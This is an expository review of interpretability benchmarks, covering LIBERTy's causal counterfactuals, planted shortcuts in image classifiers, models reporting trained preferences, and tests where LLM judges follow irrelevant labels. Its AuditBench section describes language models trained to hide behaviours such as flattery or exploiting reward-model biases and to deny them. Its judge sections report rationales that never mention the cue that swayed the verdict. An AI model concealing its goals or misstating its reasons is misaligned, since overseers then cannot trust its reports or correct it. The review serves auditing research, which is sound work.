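This only requires the explanation to rank the effects correctly, not to get their sizes right. If a hiring model responds more to experience than to gender, the explanation has to rank experience above gender.

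They proved that counterfactual methods always meet this requirement, whereas any method that relies only on patterns in observed data can violate it, because a hidden common cause could reverse the true order of two effects without changing the observed data. But the guarantee for counterfactuals holds only if the rewrites produce, on average, the same output as a real change in the concept, and the theorem can't establish this for ChatGPT's rewrites.

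### LIBERTy: texts from a causal model

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) regard human edits as an imperfect reference, because a worker who rewrites a restaurant review to make a rude waiter friendly has to guess what the diner would have written after better service. They instead generate the original text with a program, then run the program again with one concept changed.

The program is a structural causal model, which is a list of variables, each with a formula that calculates it from random noise and the variables that influence it. Toker and colleagues wrote three such models, which produce interviews with nurses, posts on a medical forum, and personal statements by job applicants. Classifiers predict workplace violence from the interviews, a disease from the posts, and the applicant's quality from the statements.

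In the hiring model, chance determines race, gender and age. These influence education, which influences work experience, certificates and other concepts. Three of the formulas are:

- education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise
- work experience = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise
- certificates = 0.15 × (education + work experience) + noise

Each variable has numbered levels, and the program rounds the result to the nearest level. GPT-4o then writes a statement of about 300 words that includes all the values. It also receives a template for the structure and a persona with details such as the applicant's motivation, which keep the statements from all sounding alike.

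To create a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, keeps the noise values the same, and recalculates every concept that depends on the changed one. GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the same template and persona, always picking the most probable next word so that random sampling adds no other differences.

Suppose the applicant is a Hispanic woman aged 33 to 44. The model codes her race as 1, her age group as 1 and her gender as 0. Let the noise be 0.5 for education and 0.1 for both work experience and certificates. Changing her gender to male has these results:

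| Concept | Original: woman | Counterfactual: man |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.3, a bachelor's degree | 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.7, a master's degree |
| Work experience | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9, 6–10 years | 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.2, 6–10 years |
| Certificates | 0.15 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.4, none | 0.15 × 3 + 0.1 = 0.55, has certificates |

GPT-4o therefore writes the new statement for a man with a master's degree and certificates.

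Now suppose that a hiring model gives these probabilities for "not recommended", "potential hire" and "recommended":

- **Original:** (0.20, 0.60, 0.20)
- **Counterfactual:** (0.10, 0.50, 0.40)

The individual effect of the change in gender is the difference, (−0.10, −0.10, +0.20).

### Scoring an explanation

One of LIBERTy's two scores for local explanations, error distance, measures how far an explanation's estimate is from the true effect, so a perfect estimate scores 0. It averages the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, the difference between their overall sizes, and their cosine distance, which compares their directions. If an explanation estimates the effect of gender as (−0.05, −0.10, +0.15), the three quantities are 0.07, 0.06 and 0.02, so the error distance is 0.05.

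The other score turns order-faithfulness into a number for individual cases. Suppose that adding volunteer work to the same applicant's statement has a true effect of (−0.04, −0.02, +0.06), but the explanation estimates (−0.08, −0.02, +0.10). For each outcome, one subtracts the effect of volunteering from the effect of gender and looks at the sign:

| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
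|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | −0.06 | −0.08 | +0.14 |
| Explanation's difference | +0.03 | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| Same sign? | No | Yes | Yes |

The order-faithfulness is 2/3. Random guesses would average about 0.5, and a perfect explanation scores 1.

### Which methods came closest

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained three, DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5, on the generated texts. They only prompted the other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, so these two are LLM judges. For example, they told GPT-4o to act as an HR specialist and give each applicant a 0, 1 or 2.

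They compared eight explanation methods from four families:

- **Rewriting:** Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro edits the text to change a concept, and the effect is the change in the explained model's output.
- **Matching:** five methods search a set of existing texts for the three most similar ones that have the new value of the concept, and compare the model's outputs. They differ in how they measure similarity.
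- **Concept erasure:** a method called LEACE removes information about a concept from the model's internal activity.
- **Concept attribution:** ConceptShap calculates Shapley values for concepts, but only across a whole dataset.

These are the results for local explanations, averaged over the three datasets. The columns for individual models give order-faithfulness:

| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o |
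|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the task | **0.34** | **0.74** | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Matching by concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Matching by concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Matching by sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Matching by a network not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
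| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.41 | – | – |

The best method matched texts using a network that Toker and colleagues had trained to predict the same labels. Its average order-faithfulness was 0.74, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Its best result, 0.88, overstates how well it works in general, because the network it used to compare texts and the model it was explaining were both DeBERTa models trained for the task. On GPT-4o it led the next method by only 0.02, and on Llama-3.1 no method did much better than chance.

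Matching also came first for global explanations, where the task is to rank concepts by their average effect. The same method ordered about 84% of concept pairs correctly, compared with about 41% for ConceptShap on the three trained models. But the three concepts with the most influence on GPT-4o's hiring scores were work experience, education and race, and the method listed age instead of race, a mistake that would matter to an auditor.

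### Why rewriting did so badly

Having a language model rewrite the text was the best approach on CEBaB but close to guessing on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues argue that this is because methods score higher on CEBaB when they imitate human editors. Language models edit short reviews much as people do, so their rewrites resemble the reference texts. The success of the small model trained on human edits fits this explanation.

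In LIBERTy, changing one concept also changes others. An editor asked to turn the woman in the example into a man has no reason to add a master's degree as well. Gemini was not given the formulas that link the concepts, whereas matching uses texts that those formulas produced.

But this can't be the whole explanation. In the disease data, most symptoms have no influence on each other, so an editor could usually change one without changing the others. Yet rewriting did worst there, with an error distance of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. For Llama-3.1 on that data, order-faithfulness was only 0.10, far below what random guessing would give. Perhaps many rewrites left the model's output unchanged, which would give no order to compare.

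Toker and colleagues tested four rewriting prompts on the hiring data with the three trained models. They describe the one they chose for the main experiments as the best. It told Gemini which concepts to hold fixed and which might change as a result. But a prompt that listed all the concepts and allowed adjustments did slightly better, with an error distance of 0.54 instead of 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 instead of 0.54. The difference is much too small to close the gap with the best matching method.

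### GPT-4o and demographic concepts

The same pairs of texts show how strongly each model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the probabilities and average them over many applicants. They compare the result with the concept's effect on the applicant's quality according to the causal model:

| Concept | Effect in the causal model | DeBERTa | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
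| Race | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Gender | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Age | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Education | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Work experience | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Certificates | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Volunteering | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

GPT-4o responded weakly to race, gender and age. Toker and colleagues think this is probably because its developers trained it to disregard such characteristics.

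The rest of the table makes that doubtful. GPT-4o's response to education was also half the effect in the causal model, and its response to certificates was proportionally even weaker. GPT-4o had never seen the causal model's formulas, so there is no reason to expect its responses to match them. And because gender affects an applicant's quality only through education and the concepts that depend on it, a model that gives education less weight will also seem less sensitive to gender. In the nurse interviews, the effect of race was larger for GPT-4o (0.72) than in the causal model (0.48).

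These figures can't show whether GPT-4o discriminates. In the example, the man also has a better degree than the woman, so a hiring model that ignored gender would still respond to the change. To detect direct discrimination, an auditor needs pairs that differ only in the protected characteristic, like the loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion.

### What the known answer depends on

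Toker and colleagues acknowledge that their causal models simplify reality, but argue that this doesn't affect the benchmark because an explanation should describe the model being explained, not the world. The argument is sound, but the causal model also defines what "the effect of gender" means. If its designers had left out the influence of gender on education, the same hiring model would have had a different known answer, and Gemini's simple edits might have come closer to it. Some of the assumptions are also crude. For example, the formula for education adds a number for race, which rises from 0 for Black applicants through Hispanic and white applicants to 3 for Asian applicants.

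The designers also choose which concepts to include, but real texts contain concepts that nobody has labelled. *MCCE* (2024) examines this problem on CEBaB by hiding one or two of the four concepts from the explanation methods.

The results also depend on GPT-4o, which writes both texts in each pair. Toker and colleagues publish a pair in which only the applicant's socioeconomic status should change, from low to medium. But the new statement also mentions leading teams and increasing client engagement, which the original does not. If a model scored the new statement higher, the benchmark would attribute the whole rise to socioeconomic status. This is correct by the benchmark's definition, because the extra achievements are part of what GPT-4o writes when the status changes. But it would mislead someone who asked how much social background mattered.

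Thirteen people checked samples of the texts. They rated the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility and found 94% of the concept values in the texts. The hiring data scored lowest on both, at 4.1 and 85%. A concept that GPT-4o leaves out of a statement can't influence a model that reads the statement, so some of the known effects are probably too small.

GPT-4o is also one of the five models explained in the benchmark, and it may react differently to its own prose than to an applicant's. In response to concerns about artificial text, Toker and colleagues argue that language models now write a growing share of what other models read. This defence is reasonable for personal statements, many of which a chatbot has probably helped to write, but weaker for interviews with nurses.

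## Tests on models trained to hold a known preference or flaw

A model that learned from data can also have a known answer, if the tester chose what it would learn. The tester trains a preference or flaw into the model, checks the model's behaviour to confirm that the training worked, and then sees whether an explanation reveals that preference or flaw. For example, someone could train an LLM judge to favour answers that mention Norway, confirm that adding a mention of Norway raises the score, and then look for Norway in the explanations. The trigger-word model in XAI-Units was a simple case of this design.

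### Shortcuts planted in image classifiers

Earlier tests of this kind used photographs. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures in which every bird had sky behind it and every dog had a bamboo forest. The network then sorted 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them into the matching class, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

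They scored how visually similar the heatmaps from 15 attribution methods were to two versions of the right answer, with 1 meaning identical. One version put all the importance on the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on it, and the other two scored below 0.1. This version is too strict, because the network may also use the animal. The other version multiplied the background mask by the heatmap for the same background without an animal, and every method scored at least 0.78. It is too lenient, because it mainly tests whether the heatmap stays the same when an animal is added. VarGrad scored 0.08 on the strict version but 0.98 on the lenient one, the highest score of any method.

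The methods were worse at revealing wrong labels in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and found that a picture's heatmap looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. For the model with the planted shortcut, the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Most noticed that the heatmaps highlighted unexpected parts of the picture, but some still recommended the model.

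Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a better check and a harder question. They pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age. Their check took X-rays without a tag that the network had placed in other age groups, and measured how often adding the tag moved them into the pre-puberty group:

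spurious score = P(*f*(*x* with tag) = pre-puberty, given that *f*(*x*) ≠ pre-puberty)

A network counted as flawed if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every planted signal. This check shows that the tag can override the rest of the image, which accuracy on tagged images alone would not show.

They then gave tagged images to both kinds of network and measured how closely each heatmap matched the area of the tag. They repeated the experiment with photographs of dogs:

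| Method | X-rays, flawed network | X-rays, sound network | Dogs, flawed network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag both for the flawed networks, which used it, and for the sound networks, which ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the sound network. A highlighted tag therefore revealed little about whether the network used it. All the methods performed poorly on another planted signal, a blurred background.

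A person who doesn't know about the tag may also be inspecting images that don't contain it. On X-rays without tags, three of the four methods gave noticeably different heatmaps for the flawed and sound networks. But the difference couldn't reveal the tag, since it wasn't in the images, and a person with only one network would have no second heatmap to compare.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations lead people to reject a flawed model. They told one group of their 200 participants about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. No explanation led the uninformed group to reject the model conclusively. In the informed group, only users of TCAV, a concept-based method, rejected it. TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user specifies, so it suits people who already suspect a particular flaw.

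Later results were somewhat more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and concluded that some may be effective. Adebayo and colleagues report that a 2021 study on text by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues found that an attribution method's success depended on the task and the shortcut. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reused the planted-shortcut design to test whether a new set of faithfulness scores could help people choose a method that exposes the shortcut.

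### Asking a model for the weights behind its choices

Language models can describe their own preferences, so a tester can train a model to hold a preference and then ask the model about it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using a task much like an LLM judge's choice between two answers.

They invented 100 shoppers, each choosing one kind of thing. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each shopper had a random target weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The shopper chose the option with the higher total:

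score = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of attribute *i* and *xᵢ* is the option's value for it, rescaled so that different units are comparable. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 choices by each shopper. The training data never included the weights.

To check that the training had worked, they had each model make 50 new choices for every shopper and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. This finds the weights that best fit the choices, assuming that

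P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ *wᵢdᵢ*))

where *dᵢ* is the difference between A and B on attribute *i*. Finally, they showed the model ten more pairs for each shopper and asked only how heavily it was weighting each attribute, from −100 to 100. They averaged the ten reports. Each question was a separate conversation, so the model could not work out its weights by rereading its choices.

Here is an invented example of the comparison for Macbeth:

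| | Floor area | Ceiling height | Natural light | Quiet | Walkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight estimated from choices | 80 | −40 | 60 | −100 | 0 |
| Weight in the model's report | 20 | 40 | 50 | −50 | −60 |

Both rows average zero, so the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the product of the sums of squares:

*r* = (1,600 − 1,600 + 3,000 + 5,000 + 0) / √(21,600 × 10,600) = 8,000 / 15,131 ≈ 0.53

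The report is right that the model favours large, bright, noisy condos. But it gives the wrong sign for ceiling height, so it would mispredict the choice between two condos that differed only in that. It also mentions a dislike of walkable areas that doesn't affect the model's choices.

Plunkett and colleagues calculated the correlation over all 500 weights:

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
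|---|---|---|
| Estimated weights and target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports and estimated weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports by the original models and the trained models' estimated weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The correlation of 0.54 is close to the one in the Macbeth example, so these reports were informative but often wrong about particular attributes. The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the planted weights, so the trained models were not just guessing what shoppers usually want.

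Plunkett and colleagues trained the models further on the correct weights for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The resulting correlations of about 0.75 are close to the highest that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own choices, which is about 0.80.

However, a report can correlate perfectly with the true weights and still be wrong. If the model had reported (90, 30, 80, 0, 50) for Macbeth, the correlation would be 1, because each number is half the true weight plus 50. Yet the report would wrongly indicate a preference for high ceilings. The weights also describe a standing preference and don't explain any single choice. For example, natural light can have a large weight but be irrelevant to a choice between two equally bright condos.

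Plunkett and colleagues also tested whether training models to report accurately improved their reports of preferences the researchers had not planted. They had the models choose for 100 new shoppers, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal. The correlation between reported and estimated weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This result is the most useful for explaining ordinary models, but it is also the least certain. Random weights had ruled out common sense as the source of accurate reports, but these preferences weren't random, so common sense could be the source here. A model that assumes most people like cheap, tasty cereal may use that assumption both to choose a cereal and to describe how it chose. The training may have taught the models to express such assumptions better on the numerical scale.

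### Repeating the test on other models

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models. Plunkett worked on both studies, so the replication is not fully independent. The researchers trained five sizes of the Qwen3 model on choices made by 100 characters. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between estimated and target weights, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the new weights.

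In a more carefully tuned version of the largest model, accurate reports came long after accurate choices:

| Training step | Estimated and target weights | Reports and estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports correlated negatively with estimated weights, and Atkinson and colleagues have only a speculative explanation. They also trained Google's Gemma-4 models in 15 configurations. Some versions of the larger, 31-billion-parameter model both chose and reported accurately, while all other versions that chose well reported poorly. Two models can therefore make nearly the same choices but differ greatly in how well they explain them, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another.

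How well a model describes its preferences seems to depend on where they are stored. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which has 40 layers, described its preferences poorly when training could change every layer. It did much better when Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but training only the later layers did not help. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is stored early enough for the parts that produce descriptions to use it.

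### Correct reports that bypass the choice

A model's report can be correct without coming from the process that drives its choice. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that training could change how a model chooses and separately teach it a matching description. After learning Macbeth's choices, a model might have one mechanism for choosing noisy condos and another for stating that Macbeth dislikes quiet. Later training could then change the choices without changing the statement, which would make the statement false.

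Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't exclude this. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say the experiment controls well for guessing from the input, but note that the reports may still be stored knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) shows how easily such knowledge can arise. After researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers with randomly assigned words, the model could predict those words when asked, although nobody had trained it to make predictions about itself.

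Atkinson and colleagues looked directly for a mechanism shared by choosing and reporting. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the choices of one character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. This suggests that accurate reports tend to share a mechanism with the choices, but the two groups' scores overlapped, so the measure can't establish whether an individual model reports accurately.

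Another approach is to test whether a model's explanations still match its behaviour after that behaviour changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt were missing. The correct answers in the training data described the original model, but training altered the model's behaviour slightly. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted its new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task, so the model had not simply memorised the training answers. The effect disappeared when Guo and colleagues removed a penalty that kept the model's behaviour close to the original.

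Whether bypassing matters depends on how the report will be used. Someone who wants to know how a model weighs condos for Macbeth can use a report they have checked and found correct, however the model produced it. Bypassing is riskier for an LLM judge whose developer retrains it or applies it to new kinds of text, because a stored description may no longer match how the judge decides.

### Finding behaviours that a model hides

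In the tests above, the question specifies which attributes the model should describe. A harder test, which applies to global rather than local explanations, is to find a planted behaviour without being told where to look. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit to it. An AI agent questions a model, uses whatever tools the tester provides, and makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess describes the behaviour.

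The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58% by using another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. Tools that read the target's internal activity did less well overall.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They trained it on hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached it to models it had not been trained on. On AuditBench, an agent using the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best method in their comparison. That lead may be smaller than it looks, because Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58% for their best tool.

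The add-on was better at revealing individual habits than the reason behind them. For a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the model's answers revealed 16 of 52 known behaviours with the add-on and two without it. But the answers never revealed that the model was trying to get high reward-model scores, the hidden goal linking those behaviours.

Some models in such a benchmark don't have a reliable known answer. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B did, and only seven passed. If an explanation leaves out a behaviour that the model rarely shows, the omission may not be an error.

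### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

The way a behaviour is planted affects test results, even when the behaviour is strong. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, and much less often on models trained on example conversations. Training on descriptions may supply wording that a model can reuse to describe its own behaviour.

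*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect while keeping the strength of the behaviour nearly constant. The researchers trained small models to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, to favour Italian food, or to bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven methods to train each behaviour, then tested whether four tools could recover it from the model's internals. Success varied greatly with the training method. The behaviour was often harder to find when they mixed it into the model's normal training than when they added it afterwards, as testers usually do. Scores from the usual tests may therefore overstate how well the tools find behaviour that a model picks up in ordinary training.

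Shenoy and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they planted a behaviour after training their add-on, models described it in 22% to 26% of responses. When the model already had the behaviour before they trained the add-on on it, the rate fell to 8% to 10%. The add-on may partly have learned to report what is new about a model, which would make it less likely to report an LLM judge's long-standing bias.

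The most direct evidence comes from behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd responses to real users' prompts and had an AI agent edit the prompts to find what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, so the names had misled the model.

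Karvonen and colleagues then asked another model to predict which edits would change a response, with or without tools that read the original model's internal activity. Three kinds of tool that had helped to uncover planted behaviours did not improve the predictions. The researchers suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas a natural cause is usually already in the prompt. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever described one as producing the other.

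The comparison is imperfect because predicting an edit's effect is a different task from discovering a hidden habit. But prediction is closer to what someone needs when they ask why an LLM judge marked down a particular essay.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own responses. Their predictions improved, but a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes just as well. The improvement is therefore not evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

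## Tests that add an irrelevant cue and read the judge's stated reasons

A tester who can't train a model can still create a known answer by adding an irrelevant cue to the prompt. If the output changes when nothing else in the prompt has, the cue caused the change. The tester then checks whether the model's stated reasons mention the cue.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced an influential version of this test in 2023. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) reports that they pushed language models towards particular answers and found that the models' step-by-step reasoning justified those answers without revealing the push. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave hints to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. These models often followed the hints but rarely mentioned them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman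 and Srivastava, 2025) describes several forms of such hints, including a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, a line of metadata containing the answer, and a visual mark beside the suggested option.

### Swapping the labels on two answers

*The Silent Judge* adapted the test to LLM judges that choose between two answers:

1. Show the judge a question and two answers, followed by a label for each, such as "written recently (in 2025)" and "written a long time ago (in 1950)".
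2. Ask the judge to pick the better answer and give a brief reason.
3. Swap the labels, leave the answers where they are, and ask again.
4. Compare the two choices, and check whether the reasons mention the labels.

The labels are invented. A judge that assesses only the text will pick the same answer both times. So will a judge that always favours the first answer, which means a preference for one position can't be mistaken for a preference for one label.

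The researchers used 100 pairs of factual explanations from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. On the factual pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950. The researchers call this 30-percentage-point gap the verdict shift rate. Labels about the author had smaller effects. Labelling one author an expert and the other unknown produced a gap of 18 points for GPT-4o. The cue acknowledgment rate, the share of rationales that mention the label, was zero for both judges and every label.

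Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label: the answer's source and date, and its author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most of GPT-4o's figures are the same as in the earlier paper, so they don't count as an independent replication. These are the results for the labels about date and education, with shifts in percentage points and mentions as a percentage of rationales:

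| Judge | Date: shift, stories | Date: mentions, stories | Date: mentions, facts | Education: shift, stories | Education: mentions, stories | Education: mentions, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 46 | 35 | 6.5 | 58 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 57 | 74 | 13 | 76 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 | 3 |
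| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 | 7 |

Claude 3 Haiku's choice of story shifted by 71 points towards the one labelled 2025, and its rationales never mentioned the date. On the factual pairs, Qwen3-235B shifted by 32 points and mentioned the date in 57% of its rationales.

Gemma and Qwen3 mentioned the labels far more often when judging factual answers than when judging stories. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on unstated shortcuts when the criteria are subjective. Another possibility is that the date is a good reason to prefer one factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 may be outdated. In that case the date is not wholly irrelevant on those pairs, and using it might be sensible. The test of the rationale still works, because a judge with a good reason for using the date can state that reason.

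### Two ways to count a shift

*The Judge Who Never Admits* defines the verdict shift rate in its method section as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. The captions of its results tables instead describe it as the difference in how often the judge picks the first answer under the two labellings.

Suppose the judge follows the "new" label in *F* of *N* pairs and the "old" label in *O* pairs, and picks the same answer both times in the rest. Then

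share of verdicts that change = (*F* + *O*) / *N*

difference in selection rates = (*F* − *O*) / *N*

If 35 of 100 verdicts follow "new" and 5 follow "old", the first measure gives 40% and the second gives 30 points.

GPT-4o's rates of 72% and 42% show only that 30 more verdicts followed "new" than followed "old". The number of verdicts that changed with the date could be as low as 30, if none followed "old", or as high as 86, if 58 followed "new" and 28 followed "old". In the latter case, GPT-4o picked the first answer both times in the remaining 14 pairs. The published figure is therefore a minimum, and at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts on stories must have changed with the date.

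The difference is the better measure of a consistent lean, because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. For the same reason, though, a small difference can't show that a judge ignored the labels. For gender, the differences ranged from about −6 to +4 points, and Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges were effectively insensitive to it. But a judge that changed 20 verdicts in favour of women and 20 in favour of men would have a difference of zero.

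Nor do the published figures show which small differences are more than chance. Arcuschin and colleagues, who tested models on job, loan and university applications, used McNemar's test, which needs both counts:

(*F* − *O*)² / (*F* + *O*)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. A difference of 6 points gives a result of 6 if the counts are 6 and 0, but only about 1.1 if they are 20 and 14.

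### Which rationales to count

A rationale that doesn't mention the label omits a cause of the verdict only if the label affected that verdict. The natural measure of acknowledgment is therefore the share of changed verdicts whose rationales mention the label. Both judge studies instead calculated the share over all verdicts.

Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date, so it never did so when its verdict changed. Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its rationales on factual answers, but that figure doesn't show how often it did so when its verdict changed. With 100 pairs and two labellings, there were 200 rationales, and 114 of them mentioned the date. If the verdict changed in 32 pairs, those pairs supplied 64 rationales and the other pairs supplied 136. Qwen3 could therefore have mentioned the date in all 64 rationales from the changed pairs, or in none of them.

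On stories, Qwen3 shifted by 74 points towards educated authors but mentioned education in 26 of its 200 rationales (13%). Its judgement therefore changed on at least 74 pairs, which supplied at least 148 rationales. Even if all 26 mentions were in those rationales, Qwen3 acknowledged the label in at most 18% of them.

Arcuschin and colleagues avoid the problem by checking for mentions of the cue only where the decision flipped. Zaman and Srivastava similarly count only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.

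Testers also have to decide what counts as a mention. On the factual pairs, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales, though its choices shifted by only 3 points. A rationale can name a label without giving it as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore don't count a statement that only repeats a fact about the applicant, but they do count one that says the fact is not a factor. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, noted loan applicants' backgrounds and called them irrelevant. If a decision changes with the applicant's background, such a denial is false, but it still counts as a mention under this rule.

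Checking thousands of rationales usually requires another model, which also makes mistakes. The detector that Arcuschin and colleagues used matched human judgement on 84% of a sample. They also tested their whole procedure on cases with known answers by instructing a model to favour certain traits and either hide or state the preference. The procedure flagged 85% of the hidden preferences and none of the stated ones.

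Zaman and Srivastava's detector agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but it was poor at identifying mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Because mentions are rare, a detector can agree with people most of the time by usually answering "no mention". They repeated some of their analyses on rationales that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

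### What a missing mention proves

The prompt in both judge studies asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better". That question is about the response, so a judge might reasonably describe its merits and leave out its date. The prompt also listed the choice before the reason, and a reason written after the choice can't have influenced it.

A short rationale can leave out a lot without being false. A judge that calls an answer clear and complete may have favoured it for both qualities, even if the label also influenced the judgement. Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests mistake this incompleteness, which no readable explanation can avoid, for unfaithfulness. In their hint experiments on three small models, a detector found no mention of the hint in the reasoning for at least 80% of the answers that switched. They offer several kinds of evidence that much of this reasoning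 was still informative.

One experiment drew 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint:

chance of a mention in *k* tries = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

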